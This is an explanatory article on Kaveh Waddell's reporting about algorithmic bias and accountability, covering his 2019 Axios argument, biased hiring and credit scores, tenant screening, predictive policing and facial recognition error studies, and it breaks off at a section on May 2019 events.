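# Kaveh Waddell's reporting on algorithmic bias and automated decisions

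## Who is Kaveh Waddell, and why does he say automated decisions escape accountability?

Kaveh Waddell is an American journalist who has written about automated decisions for The Atlantic, Axios and Consumer Reports. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or strongly shapes, such as whether a job application goes any further. Much of his work on the subject concerns algorithmic bias, which occurs when a system consistently puts one group of people at a disadvantage through differences in how it treats groups or how often it makes errors about them. In a brief story in January 2019, he explained why he thought nobody is held accountable when automated decisions go wrong.

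He began in Washington, covering technology policy for National Journal and then privacy and technology at The Atlantic. There he focused on the harm surveillance does to marginalised groups, according to a biography in the John S. Knight Journalism Fellowships' *JSK names U.S. journalism fellows for 2023-2024*. The trade publication Government Executive reprinted several of his Atlantic pieces from around the change of US administration in January 2017, including stories on border agents demanding access to travellers' phones. After a year of freelancing in Beirut, he joined the news site Axios. His Axios (2019) author page describes his beat as "AI, robotics, and other emerging tech" and lists stories up to December of that year. From 2020 to 2023 he was an investigative reporter at Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products and campaigns for consumers, according to the author's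 note under Consumer Reports' *Race-Based Kidney Tests Should End*.

Waddell now builds AI systems himself and does not seem to oppose AI as such. Hacks/Hackers' *Listening at Scale* (2026), the programme entry for a conference session in May, describes him as co-founder and principal of Verso, an AI lab for newsrooms and nonprofits whose clients include Axios. Verso also runs workshops on the possibilities and risks of AI.

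### How old decisions get into new ones

An invented example helps explain his argument. A warehouse company wants software to sort job applications. It has files on 1,000 past applicants, half from the north side of town and half from the south, with 200 qualified people in each half. Its managers favored northerners, hiring 150 of the qualified applicants from the north and 50 from the south. They hired nobody unqualified. These files are the training data, the past records from which the software learns patterns to apply to new applicants.

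The software has no information about anyone's race, but it does have postcodes. In the files, managers hired three in four qualified northerners and one in four qualified southerners. The company sets the software to pass anyone whose estimated chance of being hired is above one half, so it passes every qualified northerner and rejects every qualified southerner. The southerners' chance of being hired falls from one in four to zero.

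If 80% of the qualified northerners are white and 80% of the qualified southerners are Black, the postcode works as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for race. The managers, who went by address alone, hired 65% of qualified white applicants and 35% of qualified Black applicants. With the software, the company would hire 80% and 20% of those same two groups. The system also relies on a second proxy, which is easier to miss. The company wanted to know who would do the job well, but it had records of whom its managers had picked.

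Nandita Sampath, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, wrote in *Racial Discrimination in Algorithms and Potential Policy Solutions* (2021) that bias from the analogue world had "migrated to the digital space." At the warehouse company, the bias also increased during that move.

An audit might catch this, depending on what the auditor compares. An audit is a test, often by outsiders, of how a system performs and whether its errors affect some groups more than others. If the auditor compares the software's choices with the managers' old ones, they agree in 900 of 1,000 cases, and the product looks rather good. If she compares pass rates for qualified applicants by race, she finds 80% for one group and 20% for the other. She could also submit pairs of made-up applications that differ only in postcode, which requires no access to the code. She can't learn from any of these tests how well the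 rejected southerners would have done the work, because the company has no performance records for people it didn't hire.

A similar, real case occurred in American health care. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that researchers tested a program that picks out patients for extra care, using cost as a proxy for need. Black patients' recorded costs matched those of healthier white patients, partly because poorer people use medical services less or have a harder time reaching them, so the program was less likely to flag Black patients who qualified for the extra care. The audit found this bias, but the researchers named neither the algorithm nor its developer, and eight large insurers, two hospitals and the actuaries' professional society declined to comment. A patient who read about the finding could not tell from it whether this program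 had scored her.

### The argument of January 2019

Waddell's story led the Axios (2019) newsletter of January 11, which credits him by name, and it also has a page of its own as Axios' *AI's accountability gap*. It runs to about 400 words. Laid out as steps, the argument goes like this:

1. People usually don't know that a system has judged them. Job applicants can't tell when a start-up used AI to sort their résumés, and people on public benefits are no better placed when a government uses it.
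2. Researchers and companies work under "no fixed rules or even specific professional guidelines" for AI.
3. Many of the systems are opaque, and so are the companies that make them.
4. Companies that err therefore suffer "little more than a short-lived PR fuss".

Waddell makes all four claims in his own voice. He supports the last with two examples from 2018. MIT researchers found that facial recognition systems often got the gender of women of colour wrong, and Amazon dropped an internal recruiting tool that favoured men.

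Waddell's reasons come from his two interviewees. Frank Pasquale, an expert on AI law at the University of Maryland, told him that technology "is amplifying the inequality built into the current market", which fairly describes what happened at the warehouse company. Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, partly blamed the industry for the lack of rules, because people in it had made regulating technology seem backward. She also said "technocratic smokescreens" leave many people too intimidated to question these systems. Her point goes beyond secrecy, because someone who could read every line of the code might still feel unqualified to object to it.

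Waddell's lead story in the Axios (2019) newsletter of December 14 was about the split between reformers who would repair biased systems and reformers who would keep AI out of some decisions altogether. The same newsletter reported that companies were tightening access to their algorithms and invoking intellectual property to avoid explaining how the systems arrive at critical decisions. Cathy O'Neil, who audits AI systems, objected that "we citizens have no power to even examine or scrutinize these algorithms", which private actors use for commercial gain. According to MuckRock's *AI Now report urges government, industry, and public work together*, the AI Now institute had already called on governments and companies to stop claiming that the details of such systems are trade secrets.

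In the January newsletter, Waddell also cited a survey by the social scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, which found that 41% of American adults supported the development of AI, with less support among women, low earners and people without a college education. He suggested that this division might reflect the accountability gap, since the people who make AI are mostly rich, educated men who may not be attuned to those it affects. Perhaps it does, but the survey asked about support for developing AI, and people can be unenthusiastic about that without ever having thought about who is accountable for a rejected application. Waddell also somewhat implies that everyone else opposes developing AI, which the 41% figure does not show.

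### Does it hold up?

Waddell quotes critics but no company, and the critics are more closely connected than a quick reader would notice. His story ends with a passage from *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018), published the month before. Whittaker, the report's lead author, is also one of his two interviewees, and the report is the only document he draws on. The MacArthur Foundation, a funder of AI Now, had already used the phrase in his headline, "accountability gap," in *AI Report Recommends Stronger Ethical Safeguards*, where it appears in quotation marks as a theme of the report. The report's title page also lists Whittaker as affiliated with Google, which Waddell leaves out. She was speaking as a critic and not for the company, but a reader would probably have wanted to know.

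Nobody in the story challenges the argument. That doesn't make it wrong, but a critic could have replied that employers have always turned people down without saying why, and that a manager's reasons are at least as hard to inspect as a program's. The December newsletter quotes a version of this reply from the University of Chicago professor Sendhil Mullainathan, who held that discrimination by algorithm "can be more readily discovered" than the human kind. The invented company supports his point. Its software gives the same answer every time, so a few pairs of applications would expose the postcode rule, while a manager's bias might take hundreds of cases to show. But someone has to be able to submit those pairs, and to do it lawfully. Consumer Reports' *Algorithmic Justice* research page lists a paper on the legal barriers to this kind of auditing. Mullainathan's claim about what testers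 could find is therefore compatible with O'Neil's complaint that they can't get access.

The claim about rules is the weakest of the four. In January 2019, US law already covered several of the decisions Waddell had in mind. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race or sex, and since a 1971 Supreme Court ruling it has also covered neutral-looking practices that screen out one group without a business need. A gap of 80% to 20% is the kind of disparity that starts such a case. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused borrower to the main reasons for the refusal. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies that sell background reports to take reasonable steps to make them accurate, and lets people dispute mistakes. None of these laws makes an exception for software. In lending, they also weaken the claim that people don't know, since borrowers at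 least learn that they were refused and roughly why.

The AI Now Institute had been more careful on this point than Waddell. In its announcement of the *AI Now 2018 Report* (2018), it wrote that existing regulatory frameworks "fall well short of what's needed", which acknowledges that some exist. The law professor Danielle Citron made a similar point in an Atlantic story on credit scores, excerpted in Stanford CIS's *How Algorithms Can Bring Down Minorities' Credit Scores*. She said that laws against unfair credit practices exist but that it is hard to hold companies to them, and she called the result "the Wild West in some respects".

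Tenant screening shows that errors can persist even when a rule applies. Screening companies sell landlords reports on applicants' credit, evictions and criminal records, and must meet the Fair Credit Reporting Act's accuracy standard. Yet Upturn's *Response to the FTC's Request for Information on Tenant Screening* cites an observation by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that most of these companies seem to match records to people by fully automated means, with no regular manual check. The bureau also found that renters bear the costs of the errors and have few ways to make the companies fix them. Ariel Nelson, a National Consumer Law Center lawyer who litigates these cases, told Shelterforce (2025) that the reports are "rife with errors". Karpinski (2025) argues in *The Discriminatory Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs* that wrong and outdated results also lead landlords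 to turn down Black and Latino renters disproportionately.

So there can be an accountability gap even where a rule exists. A rejected applicant at the warehouse company has a decent legal claim on paper, but to bring it she would have to know that software had sorted her application, and she would need figures on how it treated everyone else. Waddell's conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the claim that no rules exist. The other two parts of the argument, applicants' ignorance and the software's opacity, largely hold, and they are enough to keep the law from being enforced.

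The claim about consequences holds in a weaker form. Waddell reports that Amazon withdrew its tool and that some of the companies in the MIT study revised their software. But he reports no penalties or compensation, and the companies decided for themselves what to correct. He also mentions Cambridge Analytica, the firm that used Facebook data to sway voters. That affair led the Federal Trade Commission to fine Facebook $5 billion in July 2019. The fine was for breaking promises about privacy, however, not for a biased decision about a person. The story loosely groups résumé sorting with news feeds, political persuasion and the testing of self-driving cars, but its argument fits résumé sorting far better than the rest.

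Lawmakers have since written some of the rules that Waddell found lacking. New York City passed a law on bias audits for AI and expected to start enforcing it on July 5, 2023, according to a footnote in the law review article *Race in the Machine*. State legislators considered about 17 bills on automated decisions in 2025, according to Consumer Reports' *Erroneous and Unfair AI Decision Systems* (2025). The provisions under discussion would require a company to explain a consequential decision, let the person correct wrong information behind it, and hear an appeal. California's privacy agency has adopted rules with some similar provisions, but they apply to far fewer uses of the technology.

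### Four hundred words and a long feature

Some of the trouble with the January story comes from its form. An Axios bulletin gives each point a sentence or a bullet under a stock label such as "Why it matters", and the whole December issue, with five items, was 1,342 words long. At that length, Waddell can put hiring next to benefits and medicine and suggest that the same thing is wrong in each. That comparison is useful, and a longer piece on a single system would not make it. But he can't show that the point holds for any one of them, or include the response of a company that would deny it.

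On September 17, 2020, Consumer Reports published Waddell's long feature *Medical Algorithms Have a Race Problem*, about race adjustments, the steps in medical formulas that change a patient's result according to recorded race. The feature opens with a patient whose kidney test came back with two numbers, one for Black people and one for everybody else, and traces how the difference affected his place in the queue for a transplant. Waddell presents the critics' arguments fully, along with the views of Neil Powe, a hospital's chief of medicine who thinks his colleagues are dropping the adjustment too fast, and Lesley Inker, who helped develop the formulas. The magazine later added more of Powe's reasons and a note telling readers about the change.

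"AI's accountability gap" quotes nobody in Inker's position. The feature does quote her, so readers can see which studies the two camps disagree about and form a view. One patient's history can show that a formula holds people back and how, but not how often. The feature goes deeper partly because it is longer, but also because the kidney formula is public. A reporter can print the exact number by which a laboratory multiplies a Black patient's result, which nobody could do for a hiring tool whose vendor calls the scoring rule a trade secret. Still, making the formula public had not helped patients much. Waddell warned that some of them "might never know their race had delayed a potentially lifesaving operation".

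## Can biased scores for credit, hiring and policing be repaired?

Whether a biased score can be repaired depends on what is wrong with it, and that differs a good deal between lending, hiring and policing. Lenders use risk scores to estimate how likely an outcome is for a person, such as missing payments. Employers rank applicants in much the same way, and police departments have bought software that scores places. The reformers in Waddell's December 2019 newsletter disagreed about all three uses.

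### Credit and the company people keep

The December 2016 Atlantic story that Stanford CIS excerpted is about lenders that look at an applicant's friends. Waddell was at the magazine then, but the excerpt carries no byline, so a colleague may have written it. The German company Kreditech asked applicants to share information from their social networks and treated a friend who had repaid a Kreditech loan as a good sign. In India and Russia, FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, worked with the start-up Lenddo, which checked whether applicants were in touch with good borrowers or bad ones.

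Suppose a lender marks down anyone who knows a defaulter, and that one adult in 20 has defaulted on a loan in a rich district and one in five in a poor district. If everyone has ten contacts from their own district, about 40% of people in the rich district know a defaulter, compared with about 89% in the poor one. The lender will therefore mark down more than twice as large a share of the poor district, including people who have never missed a payment.

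American law forbids creditors to discriminate by race, but friends often live near each other and share a race, so a list of friends can be a proxy for race. Danielle Citron, the law professor in the story, said the agencies that enforce the credit laws had a mixed record, and she expected them to do even less under President-elect Trump. Two years earlier, Citron and Pasquale (2014) had argued in *The Scored Society* that credit law deals with a person's credit history but not with how a company turns that history into a score. They wanted regulators to test scoring systems and people to have a real chance to challenge their scores.

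Extra data can also help people. Nextgov's *The Dark Side of Big Data* (2016) reprints another Atlantic story, this one by Waddell, about a Federal Trade Commission workshop where participants gave examples of both harm and benefit. A card company had cut some customers' limits because other people who shopped at the same stores had a history of paying late. But lenders could also count a professional licence or rent paid on time in favour of someone who had no credit score.

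### How Amazon's tool came to favour men

Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters on the tool, drawing on five people familiar with the project. In 2014 Amazon set up a team in Edinburgh to build software to rate applicants from one to five stars. The team made 500 models, each for a particular job and location, and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms from ten years of résumés, mostly from men. The models gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as programming languages, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". They marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in a women's chess club, and graduates of two women's colleges.

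A mostly male pile of résumés doesn't quite explain this. A model that compares the people a company hired with those it turned down will penalise "women's" only if managers hired women at a lower rate than men. A model that looks for résumés resembling those of past staff will penalise the word simply because few of those staff were women. Dastin doesn't make clear which kind Amazon built, and anyone trying to fix such a model would need to know.

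Amazon made the programs neutral on the terms it had found, but it couldn't be sure that the models wouldn't sort people by sex in other ways. It disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of bias and partly because the models often recommended unqualified people, with almost random results. Axios' unsigned summary, *Amazon's AI recruiter favored men* (2018), also mentions the lack of useful candidates. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the rankings but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

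### From patrols to forecasts

Predictive policing software uses past police data to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved. Waddell wrote little about it. In *How Big Data Harms Poor Communities*, the Atlantic story that Nextgov reprinted, he wrote that data from benefits and child-welfare programmes can feed back into police systems, "leading to a cycle of surveillance". He gave crime forecasts another line or two in 2019, but he didn't explain how patrols themselves can distort the records.

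The best-documented product is PredPol, which divides a city into boxes 500 feet square. Jabri (2021), in *Algorithmic Policing*, gives the formula for the expected rate of crime in a box, which she takes from a paper by people affiliated with the company:

λ = μ + Σ θω·e^(−ω·age)

Here μ is the box's long-run rate. Each recent crime in the box adds an amount that shrinks as the crime gets older. ω sets how fast it shrinks, and θ sets the size of the whole effect. In the city Jabri studied, officers received the 24 boxes with the highest rates in each district every shift. The formula doesn't include race, but it uses recorded crimes, and what the police record depends partly on where they go.

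Suppose a town has two neighbourhoods, north and south, with 100 offences a month each. Residents of each report 30 of them. The town has ten patrols, and each patrol finds two more offences a month that nobody reported. The police happen to start with six patrols in the south and four in the north, so they record 42 offences in the south and 38 in the north. The software ranks the south first, and the chief sends all ten patrols there. The next month, the police record 50 offences in the south and 30 in the north. The gap has grown from 4 to 20 with no change in crime, and it will stay at 20 because no patrols go north to find unreported offences.

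The loop is easy enough to break in this town. If the chief divides patrols in proportion to the previous month's records, the south gets 52.5% of them, then 50.6%, and soon about half, because residents' reports bring the two totals closer together. Leaving out the offences that patrols found would break the loop immediately. Neither repair helps if southerners and northerners report crime at different rates. If southerners report 36 offences and northerners 30, software that uses only residents' reports will still rank the south first.

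In an interview with Numlock News, journalists who had analysed PredPol's forecasts pointed to federal findings that Black, Latino and low-income people tend to report crimes more often. Other research suggests that people who distrust the police report crimes less often, so the skew could be in either direction in a given city.

The researchers Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes recorded in Oakland, California. It would have concentrated on Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. According to HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, it would have "sent police back into the communities they were already over-policing". This is good evidence about drug records but weaker evidence about PredPol as sold, since the company leaves drug offences out of its forecasts.

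### Old records and new landlords

An arrest record can harm someone for years. In his 2016 story, Waddell described a homeless Black man whom police had arrested 14 times, for things like loitering, without a conviction. Michele Gilman, a law professor, got the arrests expunged. But a data broker that already has a copy of the record probably won't hear about the change, and employers and landlords use software that screens people out over arrests.

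Waddell returned to this in March 2021 with a Consumer Reports story on how tenant screening holds people back after a difficult period. Nelson (2022), in *Written Testimony of Ariel Nelson*, cited the story to Maryland legislators to support her point that people lose jobs and housing because of mistakes in these reports. She explained that mistakes arise because some companies match people to records by partial names or incomplete birth dates. Helen Stokes lost a place in a housing complex for older people because a company reported two arrests that had already been expunged from her record.

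Screening companies say their error rates are very low, but they often measure errors by counting complaints. This can miss errors because many people never see their report or don't know that they can dispute it. According to figures from a lawsuit against First Advantage, one of these companies, people disputed 17,431 of the 3.5 million reports it prepared between 2010 and 2013, or half of one per cent. The company revised 14,346 of the disputed reports (82%), so the people who complained were usually right.

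Companies could repair much of this right away. In another case a court found that First Advantage could have avoided listing a man as a sex offender by checking his date of birth, because the record was his father's. Duplicate records are also not hard to remove with software. The Federal Trade Commission's complaint against the screening company RentGrow, which Compliance Alliance reposted, concerned reports that made applicants look worse than they were by listing the same case more than once.

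Even if tenant screening reports contained only correct records, they might not predict anything. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, called the information in them largely unvalidated. Housing advocates told Shelterforce that the only real guide to whether someone will pay rent is whether they have paid it before, which few of the tools consider. Yet landlords sometimes receive only a score or recommendation, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Digital Denials*. Planetizen's *Tenant Screening* (2025) reports that lawsuits have made companies such as SafeRent change their practices, while the second Trump administration has weakened federal oversight.

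### Fixers and blockers

In the Axios newsletter *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (December 14, 2019), Waddell divided reformers into two groups. Bias-fixers believe that people can remove the prejudice from these systems with better mathematics and data. Bias-blockers believe that AI has no place in some high-stakes decisions. Waddell put most big technology companies with the fixers and wrote that theirs was still the orthodox view.

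Sendhil Mullainathan argued in his New York Times column that discrimination by algorithm is easier to discover and "more easily fixed" than discrimination by people. The reasoning is that a company can alter every later decision by changing a program once, but would have to retrain its managers one at a time, with doubtful results. Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, agreed, tweeting that "Bias in data can be fixed."

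Abeba Birhane, a researcher at University College Dublin, thinks developers should first ask whether a tool is necessary. Her examples were a program that claimed to tell people's sexuality from photographs of their faces and another that guessed their ethnicity. She told Axios that bias is not something "we can solve with maths", because the idea of bias needs broader thinking.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made a third case in a widely shared presentation. He called many of these products "AI snake oil", especially those meant to predict social outcomes such as job performance or recidivism (committing another crime). He wrote that these problems are hard "because we can't predict the future", and that people forget this when AI is involved. Cathy O'Neil, the auditor, went further and called it unscientific to imagine that an algorithm can solve a problem that humans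 can't. That is plainly false as a general rule, since computers forecast the weather better than any unaided person could, so Narayanan's narrower claim is the one worth testing.

Waddell wrote that the question at the core of the debate is whether a fix for unfairness exists. We can see from his own sources that this isn't quite right, because "blocker" covers people with quite different complaints:

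- **Unequal errors.** The system errs more often about one group, or errs against it. Better data might help.
- **Poor prediction.** The system errs too often about everybody. One could make its errors perfectly equal and it would still be a bad way to choose staff.
- **Illegitimate use.** Nobody should use the system for this purpose even if it works. A program that really could identify gay people from photographs would be more dangerous than one that couldn't.

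Mullainathan replies to the complaint about unequal errors, but not to Birhane's question. His argument helps against Narayanan's objection only if the repaired system predicts well. Waddell didn't raise these points with him or with anyone else who thinks biased systems can be repaired. The issue presents two people with that view, through a column and a tweet, and eight who question it, several in new quotations.

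### Repairs in lending and hiring

The best test in lending supports about half of the case made by people who think biased scores can be repaired. *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit Scores* (Andrews, 2021) describes a study by the economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson, who used anonymised credit data on 50 million people. They needed to know whether rejected mortgage applicants would have repaid. That information was missing, just as it is for how well the southerners rejected by the warehouse company would have worked. Blattner and Nelson filled the gap by looking at how the rejected applicants had kept up with other debts, such as car loans.

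Credit scores were about 5% less accurate at predicting default for minority borrowers than for others, and about 10% less accurate for the poorest fifth. Blattner and Nelson then built models tuned to these groups, but the gap hardly changed. The problem was thin credit files. When a person has only ever had one credit card, one missed payment years ago counts for too much. With fuller records, they estimate, lenders could remove about half of the gap. So LeCun was half right about credit, and repairing that half depends more on data than on mathematics. Blattner suggests that banks could get some of this data by lending to people with low scores and seeing who repays, though they would have to accept some losses.

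These results also count against the broadest reading of Narayanan, because a score can be less accurate for some people and still be useful to a lender. Amazon's tool supports him much better. The company edited out the bias it could see and was left with a program that couldn't find good candidates, so even a complete repair would have gained it very little.

According to Fortune (2025), Derek Mobley is suing Workday, which sells software to employers, alleging that its screening technology caused more than 100 rejections over seven years because of his race, age and disabilities. By 2025 the case had become a collective action with five plaintiffs over 40. Workday calls the suit meritless and says that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that its customers keep full control. A hundred rejections might be a sign of bias but don't prove it, since many people are rejected that often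 in a bad job market. Pass rates for similarly qualified applicants would be better evidence, and litigation can make such figures public, as it did with First Advantage.

### Police forecasts on trial

In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) asked whether police departments had built forecasts on data from periods of their own misconduct. They found 13 American jurisdictions that had developed or used predictive policing while under government investigation or court-monitored agreements over corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. By comparing dates, they found that data from those periods was available to the forecasting system in nine jurisdictions. They couldn't tell in the other four. The evidence was strongest in Chicago, where they concluded that the system had used such data.

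Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that data being available doesn't mean it was used. Departments and vendors disclosed so little that the link was often impossible to trace. They also chose the 13 for their records of misconduct, so nine out of 13 is not an estimate for police departments in general, and they didn't measure any forecasts. All three worked at the AI Now Institute, and Crawford appears in Waddell's newsletter as a critic, so the study isn't quite neutral between the two camps he describes. It does cast some doubt on repairing scores by excluding certain offences. PredPol leaves out drug offences and traffic citations to avoid officers' bias, but officers also use discretion in deciding what counts as a crime and how to record it. Los Angeles police logged about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012, though nobody has shown that those records reached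 PredPol.

PredPol's forecasts became available by accident, when the company left them on an unsecured server. The Markup (2021) and Gizmodo analysed 5.9 million of them from 38 cities and counties. In 20 of the 38, most white residents lived in areas with fewer forecasts than the median area or none at all. The same was true of Black residents in four places and of Latino residents in seven. In Elgin, Illinois, the most-targeted neighbourhoods had more than double the city's average share of Latino residents. A deputy police chief there, whose department had stopped using the software, told Gizmodo for *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* that he would liken it to "policing bias-by-proxy".

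This is strong evidence about who lived in the forecast areas, but weaker evidence that the forecasts were wrong, because a map of forecasts can't show how much crime each place really had. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) says it is impossible to know for certain whether officers spent their free time in the forecast areas. In the 11 departments that released arrest records, arrest rates in those areas were the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime that day.

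The Markup also found that PredPol had turned down a repair. In 2018, a team led by one of the company's founders estimated that the software would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrolling as white residents. The team found a way to reduce the difference. This made the predictions less accurate, but the team thought they might still be more accurate than human forecasts. PredPol's chief executive said the company hadn't adopted the change because it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods". That is a serious argument if patrols protect people. Mullainathan's "more easily fixed" is true only if the owner of a system wants to fix it.

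Jabri's study is the best evidence on whether they do. She studied a city of over a million people that changed its PredPol settings on November 20, 2019. Before the change, the software used five types of crime to generate its daytime boxes, and afterwards it used seven. PredPol kept calculating boxes under the old settings without sending them to anyone. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers received before the change with similar boxes they would have received after it if the settings had not changed.

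Sending boxes to officers prevented about three serious crimes per 1,000 boxes, and she found no sign that the crimes moved to neighbouring areas. At 24 boxes a shift, a district receives 1,000 daytime boxes in six weeks, so the benefit is modest but real. This also means patrols can push the feedback loop in either direction. A patrolled area will look safer in the next forecast if officers deter more burglaries than they discover, but less safe if they mostly find offences that nobody would have reported.

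The racial gap in arrests still widened. For serious violent crime, this was because arrests of white people fell, which is hard to call a harm to Black residents. Traffic arrests are more troubling, because Jabri found suggestive evidence that arrests of Black people rose, and officers have a lot of discretion over traffic stops. Her working paper covers only one unnamed city, but its results suggest a repair that neither of Waddell's camps proposed. The city told officers to patrol the boxes as they normally would. It could keep the forecasts and tell officers to stop fewer drivers there, although the study can't show whether crime would still fall.

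## What did he report about facial recognition errors and the laws meant to limit its use?

Unlike predictive policing software, which sends officers to a place, facial recognition software identifies a person from an image of their face, so a mistake can put a particular person in jail. When Waddell wrote about the technology's errors in 2019, he repeatedly cited an MIT study of a different kind of software, which guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman.

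### The parliamentarians' portraits

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. About 80% of the people in one existing test set and 86% in another had light skin, so they collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, where women hold a large share of seats. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale. The researchers counted the three lightest types as lighter and the rest as darker.

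These are the percentages of each group whose gender the software got wrong:

| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

IBM's product got roughly 94 of about 270 portraits of darker-skinned women wrong, compared with about one of some 385 portraits of lighter-skinned men. A customer who saw only the overall accuracy of 88% would not have known about this gap.

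The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, so image quality might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the photographs were consistent and the legislators' skin tones varied widely. Microsoft's product misclassified 24% of the darker-skinned women there and no one from the other groups.

Error rates also varied by gender. Face++ did better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned women, and it misclassified 21% of all women but under 1% of men. We would expect that from a product that defaults to "male" in doubtful cases. Each company set its own cut-off between "male" and "female", and customers couldn't change it. A different cut-off might have reduced errors for women while increasing them for men, but it would probably not have closed the gap between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women.

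Raji and Buolamwini found in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) that all three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months, and that their errors on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. They also found that Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of those women, respectively. This is decent evidence that publicly naming a company leads it to improve its software. It isn't conclusive, because there was no earlier test of Amazon to compare with, and because Buolamwini and Gebru had posted their test portraits online, where any company could have tuned its software to them.

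### Guessing a gender and matching a face

A gender classifier takes one photograph and labels the person male or female. Facial recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers, compares two lists, and reports a match if they are similar enough. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, complained that people had widely cited the studies of gender classifiers as evidence against facial recognition, although those studies "did not evaluate face recognition algorithms".

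Waddell distinguished guessing a person's gender from identifying the person more clearly in January 2019 than in December. In January he called the products facial recognition but wrote that they got women's gender wrong, so a careful reader could tell what had been tested. In the December Axios newsletter on bias-fixers and bias-blockers, he wrote that the systems "struggled to identify female and darker-toned faces". Most readers would take that to mean matching a face to a name, especially in an item about bans on facial recognition. Buolamwini had been more precise in May, when she told Congress that her studies concerned "the task of guessing a gender".

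His conclusion was correct despite the mistake. Earlier research had found that matching software used by American police was less accurate for women, Black people and young adults. Five days after his newsletter, the US government published much better evidence.

### How often software matches the wrong person

The evidence came from Grother and colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million government photographs of 8.49 million people. They counted false negatives, where the software fails to match two photographs of the same person, and false positives, where it matches photographs of two different people.

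False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, while false positive rates often differed by a factor of ten to more than a hundred. On photographs from immigration applications, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters, though NIST didn't test causes. NIST also reported that when it searched 1.6 million American mugshots, false positives were more common for African American women, though some of the most accurate algorithms showed no detectable gap.

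Small error rates grow quickly in a search. Suppose software wrongly matches one in a million pairs of strangers, and police search for someone who isn't in their database. If the database has 100,000 people of the same sex, age group and ancestry, the chance of at least one false match is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%

For a group with ten times the error rate, the chance is about 63%. If police hold twice as many pictures of people like the suspect, the chance rises from 9.5% to about 18%. A group that police arrest more often will therefore get more false matches, even from software that is equally accurate for every face. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* cautions that some search algorithms don't work by simple pairwise comparison, and the formula doesn't hold for those.

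Police investigators often don't use a similarity cut-off. The software returns a fixed number of faces, say 50, and a person looks through them. If the culprit isn't in the database, all 50 are innocent. Avoiding a false match then depends on the reviewer, and Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people are often poor at comparing faces.

Facial recognition software has improved a lot since 2019. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the best algorithm in January 2025 missed about one true match in 800, at a setting that wrongly matched one pair of strangers in 33,000. But across the ten best algorithms, the false positive rate still averaged about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition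 company says the racial gap is about 1.5 times in practice. He has an interest in a low number, but he may have a point, since photographs from different countries can differ in their cameras, lighting and labelling errors.

The choice of algorithm also matters a lot. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, compares false alarms in searches of one database. With one algorithm, East Asian women set off about 200 times as many as Eastern European women, and West African women about 19 times as many. With another, no group had more than three times the Eastern European women's rate. The database held 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which explains only a little of the 200-fold gap. It held fewer West African women than Eastern European women, so group size can't explain the 19-fold gap.

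None of this covers the hardest case, a blurry still from a security camera. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. His was one of at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States that the Federation of American Scientists had counted by March 2026. Most were of Black people. Nobody knows the total number of arrests to compare this with, but New York's police made 2,878 with the technology in its first five years.

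Many of these arrests also involved bad police work. In Gatlin's case, officers steered the victim towards picking him out. Under New York's rules, a match is only a lead, yet police there arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had first described. A better algorithm would produce fewer false leads, but it might also make officers trust the remaining ones more.

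### Congress and Amazon, May 2019

Axios' *Facial recognition under fire* covered two events of May 22, 2019. The story has no byline, but Waddell probably wrote it, because the page for a June Axios podcast introduces him as the site's artificial intelligence reporter and directs listeners to the story. The podcast was about the state of the technology and "how we're being surveilled".

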